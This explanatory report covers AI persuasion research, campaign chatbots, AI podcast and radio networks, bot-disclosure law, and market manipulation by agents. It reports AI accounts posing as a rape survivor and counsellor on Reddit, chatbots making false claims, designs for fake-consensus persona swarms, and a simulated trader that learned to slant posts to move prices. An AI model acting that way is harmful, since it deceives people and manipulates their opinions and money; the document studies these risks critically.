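| Difference between models or conversations | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Training open models to choose persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| Arguing with facts and evidence instead of following a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
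| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The number of checkable claims a chatbot made affected how well it persuaded people much more than personal information did, whatever the topic. Personal information made the least difference, though many people worry that AI will study each voter to find the argument that works on them.

Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it focused on facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination they studied would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average condition had fewer than 6 claims per conversation, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

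The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to remove the errors without making the model less persuasive. But checking facts costs money, and a campaign gains little from it if listeners don't notice the errors. The errors mostly harm the voters who end up misinformed.

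### Candidates and ballot questions

People are harder to move on presidential candidates than on policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and each talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

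Vargiu and Nai report that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of that, roughly one point or less, remained a month later. The chatbots had more success with people who had opposed their candidate than with existing supporters. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, perhaps because few voters had thought much about the subject.

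The chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, and most of their statements were accurate. But those that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in every country and with every model. An accurate chatbot can also mislead by leaving things out, as David Rand, a senior author of both large studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

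### AI against champion debaters and paid canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with five groups of human persuaders to find out whether skilled people could do better. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions in writing, without being told whether they were talking to a person. The debaters among the persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

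| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but the coaching helped them only slightly, if at all.

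The AI's lead depended on speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached group. Participants could barely tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. A human debater who could paste prepared answers might narrow the gap, but the experiment didn't allow pasting.

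The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign that wants votes in November therefore gains little from a single conversation in January, and the researchers don't yet know whether repeating the conversation would help.

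These canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages. An AI removes nearly all of that expense. But the researchers also paid the people the canvassers talked to about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for the same 14 minutes, and using an AI doesn't reduce that cost.

### The cost of one persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included the cost of attention in a comparison with ordinary campaigning. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, so they calculated

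cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

In the surveys, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher. Each raised support by about 13 points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, and about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. The comparison therefore depended on how much it costs to reach people outside a survey.

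For the chatbot, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, for example, and got 55 conversations. At $3.63 each, plus 5 cents for running the model, a conversation cost $3.68. They set these results against video advertisements on YouTube that viewers can't skip:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
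|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, via Meta ads | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, via Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, via a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The language model accounts for only $1 of the cost per persuaded voter, so even free AI would leave the other $47 to $73 unchanged. A campaign that wants to cut the cost has to get voters' attention more cheaply or use a more persuasive chatbot.

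The chatbot's advantage over advertising depends almost entirely on the 0.05% in the first row. People in a survey are paid to watch a video, while people on YouTube may look away. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect a real advertisement would keep. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduces the advertisement's effect from 5 points to 0.05 points, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

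With the other answers, the result changes dramatically:

| Share of the survey effect that the ad keeps | Ad's cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| 1% | $100 |
| 2% | $50 |
| 14% | $7 |
| 60% | $1.67 |

Advertising is cheaper than all three chatbot methods once it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect. At the median expert's estimate, a chatbot whose unpaid users are recruited on Meta costs $74, about ten times as much as advertising. Making it twice as persuasive would cut that to $37, still five times as much. If the chatbot too kept only 14% of its survey effect, the cost would be between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently and that survey participants engaged with the chatbot more than people recruited on Meta did.

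Chatbots were also hard to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw an ad offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would persuade about 57,000 people. The survey site had only about 110,000 active American users, enough for the chatbot to persuade 5,500 people.

The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the effect, because someone who changes their mind about college tuition may still vote for the same party. The same is true of someone persuaded by the video, so this affects the absolute costs more than the comparison.

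### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, campaigns have begun using AI to converse with voters by text message. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. The AI may then discuss taxes or policing with thousands of voters at once, without a person approving each answer, and record what they care about.

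Vector Political, one of the companies selling this service, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is one conversation for every 83 to 125 texts. If a text costs 3 cents (an invented figure), each conversation costs $2.50 to $3.75, close to what Chen and colleagues paid per conversation on Meta.

In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, held before the autumn campaigns, the Democratic-aligned political action committee Defend Our Courts hired the AI texting company Convos to help elect Chris Taylor, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the chatbot texted 1.1 million voters and more than 10,000 replied, or about 1%. Taylor won. If all 10,000 had real conversations with the lasting 5-point effect found in the tuition experiment, the chatbot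 would have gained Taylor about 500 supporters. The true number was probably smaller, since it is harder to persuade people about candidates than about policies.

Some candidates use AI despite disliking it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict data centres. Even so, his campaign used chatbots to text voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in late October. He saw the chatbots as another way to make people feel the campaign was listening.

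Nobody has a reliable count of the campaigns that did this, and sellers say their clients prefer not to talk about their use of AI. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached roughly half of that target by July. Experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. In Texas, The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* found AI spending that ranged from six-figure sums by political committees to software subscriptions under $200. These figures include images and advertising, so they don't show what chatbots alone cost.

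Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, warns that users can lead a campaign's texting chatbot to say horrific things in the candidate's voice. The candidate would suffer much of the damage, since the quotation could be on television the same evening.

Unwanted texts, however, annoy voters and hurt every other campaign. One Ohio woman told Javaid that she received as many as five political texts a day. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with technology, says texting worked until campaigns overused it. Each campaign gains from sending another million messages but makes voters less likely to read messages from other campaigns. If AI makes replies more valuable, campaigns will have a reason to send even more first messages, and the response rate may fall further.

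### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

An agent can get attention without paying for it by joining an argument people are already having. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta". The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, and the researchers told the moderators only after finishing.

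Some comments used a generic argument. For others, a second model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the AI tailored its argument to that profile. A third version imitated comments that had earned deltas in the past. According to the researchers' draft, these were the success rates:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the user | 18% |
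| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, in the forum's style | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. Users were especially angry that the AI had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People who had shared painful experiences in reply learned they had been talking to software. The moderators filed a complaint, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter ethical review.

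The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The AI was technically a tool, since humans approved its comments. But they still let it claim to be a rape survivor, because they wanted the experiment to succeed.

The researchers decided not to publish, so outside reviewers could not properly test the analysis. There are several reasons to doubt that AI is six times as persuasive as people on the forum. The 3% baseline is an average across all other users, including those who write quick one-line replies. The analysis also left out posts that users had since deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478, and users who delete their posts may differ from those who don't. Users can award a delta to politely acknowledge a good point, even if they haven't changed their minds. And everyone who posts there has asked to hear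 opposing arguments, which most people on social media haven't.

The direction of the result is easier to believe, because later experiments with debaters and canvassers also found that AI persuaded better than people. The tiny difference between tailored and generic comments fits the finding that personal information adds little. But those later experiments recruited willing participants, so it's hard to argue that deceiving Reddit users was necessary to learn this.

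### Coordinated AI personas

A thousand accounts could change what people think everybody else believes, in addition to changing individual minds as a single account can. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents that work together while imitating ordinary social behaviour. The paper appeared in *Science* in January 2026, and its 22 authors include Rand and other researchers who worked on the large persuasion experiments.

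*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on earlier work to define a swarm as a group of agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, share relevant information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common goal with some independence. A botnet that posts the same slogan from 10,000 accounts doesn't qualify, nor does a set of invented characters that people direct closely.

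Suppose 40 residents discuss a new cycle lane online and 8 of them oppose it. If a developer adds 30 personas who also object, apparent opposition rises from 20% to 54%. Each persona can have its own street, job and reason for objecting, and can post about football for months first. A resident who finds none of the arguments convincing may still conclude that most neighbours oppose the lane. The fake letters to regulators work similarly, but the personas also target the public.

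Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect much smaller effects. They argue that most people will go on consuming little political news whatever AI produces, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. A swarm's posts have no effect on people who don't see them. Nyhan and colleagues do expect AI to help groups that previously couldn't afford to produce propaganda or monitor people on a large scale. They also worry that governments that control how AI is built could put their own version of events into it.

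The available evidence mostly supports the sceptics. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed, although their components are emerging. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, call the evidence on how AI affects democratic life "limited and mixed". The persuasion effects had also declined sharply by September 2026, which counts against the idea that brief contact with AI permanently changes people's politics.

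But the experiments tested one conversation at a time, and they didn't measure what happens when someone seems to be in the minority for months. A successful swarm would also be hard to detect, because its accounts would look like real people's. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with something conspicuous, such as a television advertisement.

### Laws that make bots identify themselves

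In 2018, California passed the first American law against political bots that pretend to be people, and it took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to intentionally mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A deployer who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person.

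These conditions leave several gaps. The Zurich accounts weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election, so the law probably wouldn't cover a similar experiment in California. An organisation that wants to change opinions on immigration between elections could make the same defence. A deployer might also argue that an account isn't a bot if an employee approves every message. The law also doesn't require large platforms to find bots themselves.

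Later laws require disclosure under different conditions. Utah's 2024 law requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI if a consumer asks, and Maine's 2025 law requires them to disclose that a commercial chatbot is AI if it could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Neither law is mainly about politics. The EU's AI Act is more general and requires developers to design AI systems so that people dealing directly with them know they are AI, unless this is obvious.

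Javaid reports that California and North Dakota require a disclosure in the first message of a campaign text exchange, and that New Jersey may soon do the same. The wording matters because some terms can also describe people. The Wisconsin chatbot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant", a title also used by some human secretaries who work from home.

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't seem to make its arguments less convincing. In their tuition experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot to identify itself as a person or an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, compared with a total effect of 0.36, though given the uncertainty in that estimate, disclosure could have reduced the effect by up to about a fifth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.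 In Lin and colleagues' studies, the AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to (Nature Asia, 2025).

Disclosure may have cut the success rate of the sales calls by 80% because a customer can hang up as soon as a caller admits to being a machine. The participants in these experiments had already agreed to a conversation, usually for pay. Disclosure may therefore drive many listeners away without making the argument much less persuasive to those who stay. If it halved the number of people who replied to a campaign's texts, it would double the cost of each persuaded voter.

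Convos disputes that disclosure puts people off. In *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the company told Campaigns & Elections that some voters reply more readily and talk longer when they know they're texting with an AI. This is an anecdote from a company that sells AI conversations, but it's plausible for voters who want to ask a basic question about a candidate without feeling judged.

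If chatbots still persuade people who know they are talking to a chatbot, a law requiring disclosure won't protect voters from false claims. It does let people decide whether to spend ten minutes on the conversation, and warns them that the sympathetic neighbour with the same problem may not exist. A registered campaign can easily comply by adding a few words to its first text. The developer with 30 invented residents would have to give up the whole scheme to comply, and so has a strong incentive to break the law and hope that nobody traces the accounts.

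## Inception Point AI and automated broadcasting

Invented personas also present podcasts. By late 2025 Inception Point AI, an American start-up with eight employees, had released at least 175,000 episodes, according to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*. Its hosts are AI characters with names like Nigel Thistledown. Unlike a swarm of fake neighbours, which has to change people's minds, a podcast network only needs listeners to stay until the advertisement.

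### How an episode gets made

TheWrap and an interview with chief executive Jeanine Wright in Podcast Business Journal's *Jeanine Wright* describe roughly these steps:

1. AI models scan the internet and give staff a list of ideas. Staff choose from it, mostly avoiding subjects that the models handle badly.
2. A staff member pairs the topic with one of more than 120 AI personalities, each with a backstory and a few flaws.
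3. Software generates the episode in about an hour, including the synthetic voice. Several language models cross-check the content for invented facts.
4. The episode goes out on platforms such as Spotify and Apple under a title people would search for. A show about whales is called "Whales".
5. An automated market fills the advertising slots, so nobody has to find a sponsor.

Some biography series need even less work, because an agent picks people in the news and makes a new episode whenever something happens to them. In September 2025 it produced an episode about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and staff then made several more shows on the subject. Wright says the first new show was up within an hour and that the company soon had three of the top five results for Kirk's name on Apple and Spotify.

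Staff check episodes mainly when a mistake would be embarrassing. Wright says they listen to political and news episodes before publication and also review health advice. But a new Kirk episode came out within 15 minutes of an arrest, which left little time for checking. For topics such as knitting or gardening, the company relies on the software. "There's no way we're listening to the overwhelming majority of our content," Wright told Podcast Business Journal.

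### Twenty listeners

The company put the cost of an episode at $1 and said it made a profit once about 20 people had listened. The sum is

listeners needed = cost of an episode ÷ advertising income per listener

so each listener has to bring in 5 cents. That is a lot for a short programme. If an advertiser pays 1 cent per listener for each slot (an invented rate), the episode needs five advertisements, and one of the network's self-help shows lasts only three minutes. With a single advertisement, the break-even audience rises to 100.

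The $1 figure also leaves out overheads, as The Hollywood Reporter's *5,000 Podcasts. 3,000 Episodes a Week. $1 Cost Per Episode* notes. If the eight employees each cost $100,000 a year, that adds $5.13 to the cost of each of the year's 156,000 episodes. The table compares this with a podcast that takes a host and an editor 20 hours in total at $30 an hour, and assumes each listener is worth 5 cents.

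| Programme (partly illustrative) | Cost per episode | Listeners needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI, production cost only | $1.00 | 20 |
| AI, with a share of salaries | $6.13 | 123 |
| Made by people | $600 | 12,000 |

TheWrap reports 12 million downloads over the network's lifetime, or about 69 per episode. That is well above 20 but well below 123. The average hides the few popular episodes, and not everyone who downloads an episode plays it. At 5 cents each, those downloads would have earned $600,000 in a little over two years. After $175,000 in production costs, $425,000 would be left to pay eight people and cover all other expenses.

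A $1 episode is more appealing when nobody knows which subjects will attract listeners. A company can try 100 topics for $100, and one episode with 2,000 listeners pays for 99 that nobody plays. Making 100 episodes with human producers costs $60,000. Salaries have little effect on this comparison in the short run, because the company pays them whether or not it makes another episode. The company can therefore justify making a programme for 30 people with an unusual hobby, which no human producer could afford to do for the advertising alone.

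### Why nobody listens first

A reviewer for Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows* listened to 19 episodes totaling 202 minutes, an average of 10.6 minutes each. If that is typical, the company's weekly output takes about 530 hours to play. To hear all of it, each of the company's eight employees would have to listen for about 66 hours a week.

Paying somebody $30 an hour to hear each episode once would cost $5.30, over five times as much as making it. Before salaries, the break-even audience would rise from 20 to 126. As with the unchecked letters, human approval would be by far the largest part of the cost, and here it exceeds the $3.45 that an episode with 69 listeners brings in. The check is worth it only if it prevents more than $5.30 of expected loss to the company. A false accusation in a news episode could easily cost that much but a mistake about a knitting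 stitch won't, so it makes commercial sense for the company to check its news episodes and not its hobby ones.

Errors may matter more to listeners than to the network. A local pollen report with the wrong day's figures could lead someone with asthma to go for a run when pollen is high, and the network would still earn its 5 cents. Small audiences also make errors harder to discover, since an episode with 30 listeners is less likely to reach anyone who knows the subject well enough to complain.

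### Late 2026

Inception Point has largely left this business. According to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026), it now calls itself Liquid Studios and has only 300 active shows, which it no longer tries to make money from. An earlier count by Indicator found 4,749 shows listed under its Quiet Please brand. Wright has called some of the publicity "a PR strategy to get attention" but insists that the catalogue was never a stunt. The company now wants to transform existing content instead of generating programmes from scratch.

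That casts doubt on the claim that 20 listeners were enough, because a network that made a profit on each episode would have little reason to stop selling advertisements. The salaries may explain why it stopped, or advertisers may have paid less than 5 cents per listener, but the company hasn't published accounts that would show the reason.

Others have made the model even cheaper. In November, Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) described Beatline Sports, a network on which a single engineer publishes more than 2,000 podcasts a day at an apparent cost of 5 cents each. It had 158,208 downloads in 30 days, or about 2.6 per episode at 2,000 episodes a day. With advertising at 5 cents per listener, each 5-cent episode would earn 13 cents. However, the engineer hasn't found a podcast host that will provide advertising and asks for donations, so a private company's refusal to do business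 with the network has so far limited its income more than the size of its audience has.

### Radio stations with $20 each

Inception Point's staff still chose topics and managed the company's money. Andon Labs, an AI start-up in San Francisco, handed those jobs to AI models too. It gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each a radio station and $20, and told them to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. The models controlled the music, programming and finances, dealt with listeners and had to find their own sponsors, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

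Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment AI Agents Aren’t Ready for Radio* (2026) puts the stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars over about six months. Even $400 would be about $17 per station per month. Gemini's station got the only real sponsorship deal, worth $45. Claude's station spent its budget on protest songs, and its presenter tried to quit on air.

One run per model is weak evidence of which is the best broadcaster, and newer models might do better. But the stations show how much the podcast business depended on step five. Inception Point's software never had to convince a café owner to sponsor a show, while the radio agents had to win sponsors this way and found almost none.

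### What listeners gain and lose

The strongest case for automated broadcasting is local and specialised information. A town may have no radio station to report its pollen count, and a lower-league football club may have no podcast. Synthetic presenters could serve both for a few dollars a week. People who can't easily read a screen gain more from this than those who could look up the same information in seconds.

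The information has to be right, though, and the evidence on quality is discouraging. Indicator's reviewer heard groans, randomly repeated words and incomprehensible sentences, and found the rest to be mostly basic facts wrapped in metaphors. Podnews reports that Beatline's shows mispronounce names and contain factual errors in almost every episode. Neither source gives an error rate from a random sample, and nobody has compared the error rate of AI-made podcasts with that of small human-made ones, some of which are also poor.

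The care put into a show seems to matter more than whether its voice is synthetic. *The Thieves Guild*, an AI-voiced fantasy drama that Podnews cites as an example of AI used with human oversight, has reached a million downloads. That is a twelfth of what Inception Point's network had received from 175,000 episodes.

Machine-made shows seem to take little listening time from human ones. Beatline's episodes last about three minutes, so its monthly downloads amount to roughly 8,000 hours even if people play every one to the end. Listeners in Britain alone spend 105 million hours a week on podcasts, according to Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026). Crowding out is a greater concern in search results, which have only a few places at the top. Inception Point took three of the first five for Charlie Kirk, a subject that every newsroom was covering.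 A network that follows search trends has as much reason to compete for such subjects as to serve neglected hobbies.

The advertising money has also been small. Podnews reports that Message Heard, a British company that used people to make podcasts, went into liquidation after apparently losing more than $5.3 million in four years and leaving 14 freelancers unpaid. Even with all of the $600,000 that Inception Point's downloads might have earned, it would still have lost over $4.7 million. A fan who makes a podcast about one small club is more vulnerable, because 50 listeners lost to a free automated rival could be most of the audience.

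Many people dislike AI hosts regardless of quality. In a survey of 5,473 American adults, Sounds Profitable's *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026) found that 51% considered AI-generated hosts unacceptable and 22% acceptable. Among people who hadn't expected their latest encounter with AI-generated content, or weren't sure whether they had, 48% felt annoyed or tricked. But Wright says that very few listeners leave when a host says it is an AI. Both can be true, because people who object may never start the episode. Wright also has a commercial reason to play down the problem.

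### Who has to label what

Inception Point didn't disclose its use of AI at first but later added notices to its shows. None of Beatline's podcasts has one. In the European Union, this is now partly a matter of law. Article 50 of the AI Act divides the duties between deployers and providers, who develop AI systems. The main ones for broadcasting, as set out in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* and related guidance, are these:

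| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that deals directly with people | Make sure they know it is AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if the system was already on the market |
| Deployer of a deepfake | Label it | 2 August 2026 |
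| Deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Say that AI generated it, unless the editorial exception applies | 2 August 2026 |

The extra four months came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The delay, which has now ended, covered only the marking duty for older systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

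According to the wording quoted by Pinsent Masons, the exception for text requires that the content has gone through "human review or editorial control" and that a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that the Commission's guidelines require a substantive review, not a cursory check, and that a publisher loses the exception if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. The guidelines also define public interest broadly enough to include politics, public health and scientific developments. They aren't binding, as Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) points out, so courts could read the law differently.

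Podcasts fit these categories badly. The rule on public-interest content refers to text, not audio. A deepfake can be audio, but it must resemble existing persons, objects or places, among other conditions, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. A clone of Joe Biden's voice clearly meets that condition, but the invented presenter Nigel Thistledown arguably doesn't. On a literal reading, a news podcast with an invented presenter might therefore need no audible label, while a published transcript of the same episode would need a label. The marking duty does cover synthetic audio, but the mark is meant for software and doesn't inform listeners.

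Where the text rule applies, a publisher can add a label, which costs almost nothing, or pay for a review. If an episode brings in $3.45, a $5.30 review isn't worth buying, even if the label would drive away every listener. If it has 1,000 listeners and brings in $50, the review is worth buying once the label would drive away more than about 11% of them. Article 50 therefore gives popular publishers some reason to have a person read the text, but small automated publishers are better off labelling it and publishing it unread.

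### The editor who hasn't read the text

An editor traditionally reads an article before publication and takes responsibility for it afterwards. Automated publishing separates these two jobs. The model that wrote the script can't be held responsible for it because it has no legal personality. The employee who picked the topic may never have seen the script, and the firm that supplied the voice had no say in the subject. The company can take responsibility, since the Act allows a legal person to hold editorial responsibility. Inception Point could therefore name itself as the editor of 3,000 episodes a week, but without a review it still wouldn't qualify for the exception.

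Inception Point's rules control which subjects its software covers, but nobody at the company knows what a particular episode about whales tells its listeners. The company could argue that it still exercises editorial control by avoiding risky topics, fixing the format and having several models check each script. Newspaper editors don't read every football result either, but an editor who delegates to a sub-editor relies on a person who has read the page and can answer questions about it.

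Holding a company responsible for what it publishes is useful even when nobody has read the text. A company that expects to pay for libel will keep its software from accusing people of crimes, and it can afford to check a sample. At Inception Point's old rate of output, listening to one episode in ten would take 53 hours a week and would probably reveal a host who mispronounces every name.

All this depends on being able to find the publisher. Since September 2026, Meta's Muse assistant has been able to research a podcast, record it with artificial voices and host it on Meta's servers. Podnews found more than 20 such shows, and it doubts that the self-described network owner behind one of them exists.

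## An agent that trades and posts at the same time

A deployer whose agent both trades and posts can profit from price changes that the agent's posts cause. For example, an automated podcast earns a few cents per listener from advertising, but its publisher could earn far more from the same listener by owning shares in a company the podcast praises.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent buys 10,000 shares at £10.00 and then posts an enthusiastic message about the company to 50,000 followers. One follower in 500 responds by buying 100 shares. Their orders push up the price, and the agent sells them its 10,000 shares for an average of £10.15. By the next day the price is back at £10.00. If a post also brings in £50 of advertising, the deployer's gain is:

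| | Agent doesn't post | Agent posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent owns no shares** | £0 | £50 |
| **Agent owns 10,000 shares** | £0 | £1,550 |

The extra £1,500 comes from the 100 followers, who lose £15 each. Few people would complain to a regulator about £15.

An agent that both trades and posts can buy first and then make the market price wrong with its post, so it doesn't need a forecast or a price that is already wrong, as a good forecaster does. It also doesn't need to persuade many people. The effect of AI conversations on political opinions mostly fades within months, but that matters little to a trader who may need the effect to last only an hour.

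### A simulated trader with a social media feed

People have talked up their own shares for centuries. With software, the same scheme could arise without anybody planning it. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested this in a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund over five days. The main trader was a reinforcement-learning program, which acted about every 30 seconds:

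1. It received its own holdings and open orders, along with recent snapshots of the order book.
2. It chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, and the second set a tone between extremely negative and extremely positive.
3. A language model wrote a post about the share in that tone and added it to a simulated social media feed.
4. The program's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action.

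A second trader, the follower, acted about once a minute. It randomly sampled recent posts. A language model had written most of these posts from the historical orders. Another program labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and the follower bought or sold according to the prevailing sentiment.

Byrd rewarded the main trader for profit and never told it to manipulate anybody. The trader had no information about what its second number did, and it couldn't observe the feed. It could only learn which pairs of numbers tended to come before a rise in the value of its portfolio.

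Byrd ran the two traders together 180 times with the posts switched off and 180 times with them on:

| Average result per share in a one-hour session | Posts off | Posts on |
|---|---|---|
| Main trader | $533 profit | $803 profit |
| Follower | $17 loss | $20 loss |

Posting raised the main trader's profit by about 50% on average, and profit rose in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the trader had learned to set the tone of its posts so that the follower's trades moved prices in its favour.

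That conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The main trader gained an extra $270 per session, while the follower lost only about $2.50 more, so most of the gain can't have come from the follower. Some of the rest may have come from the replayed orders, because recorded buy orders still go through at prices that real traders would have refused. Some may also be due to chance. Byrd reports no significance test, and if every run counts as independent, the gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error (researchers usually look for about 2). The study also doesn't report whether the posts were more cheerful when the trader held more shares, which would be more direct evidence.

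The comparison also covers only hours of trading on which the program had already practised. In an earlier test without the follower, the program's average profit fell from more than $500 in the practised hour to $20 in an unfamiliar half-hour later the same day. The follower always acted on the posts in its feed, whereas a real investor who lost money by doing so might stop reading them. Byrd suggests replacing the follower with a trader that can learn when to ignore the posts.

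The simulation therefore can't show whether such an agent would make money on a real exchange, or how much. But it does show that the scheme needs only a reward for profit, control over the tone of a post, and someone who trades on what they read.

### Truth Terminal

The best-known real case, a looser example than the simulation, is Truth Terminal, an AI account on X that became famous in 2024 for promoting a cryptocurrency. Its creator, the New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey, trained a version of Meta's Llama model on his own conversations with Claude Opus. The account posted jokes, manifestos and a mock religion based on a notorious obscene internet image. In the summer of 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin as a grant, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025).

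On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT, named after the same joke. The Information reports that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey. But Ayrey told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and approved the post after it endorsed the coin every time.

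Traders then sent GOAT to the bot's wallet as a gift. They commonly do this with public figures, hoping the recipient will promote the coin and raise its price. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, dates the bot's first million dollars to 20 October, when its roughly 1.93 million tokens reached 52 cents each. About a month after GOAT's launch, all the coins in existence were worth more than $1 billion.

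Press coverage described an AI that had made itself rich, but people did most of the work:

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the posts | The model |
| Choosing among its drafts and releasing them | Ayrey |
| Creating GOAT | An unknown person |
| Putting GOAT in the bot's wallet | Traders who hoped for publicity |
| Controlling the wallet | Ayrey |

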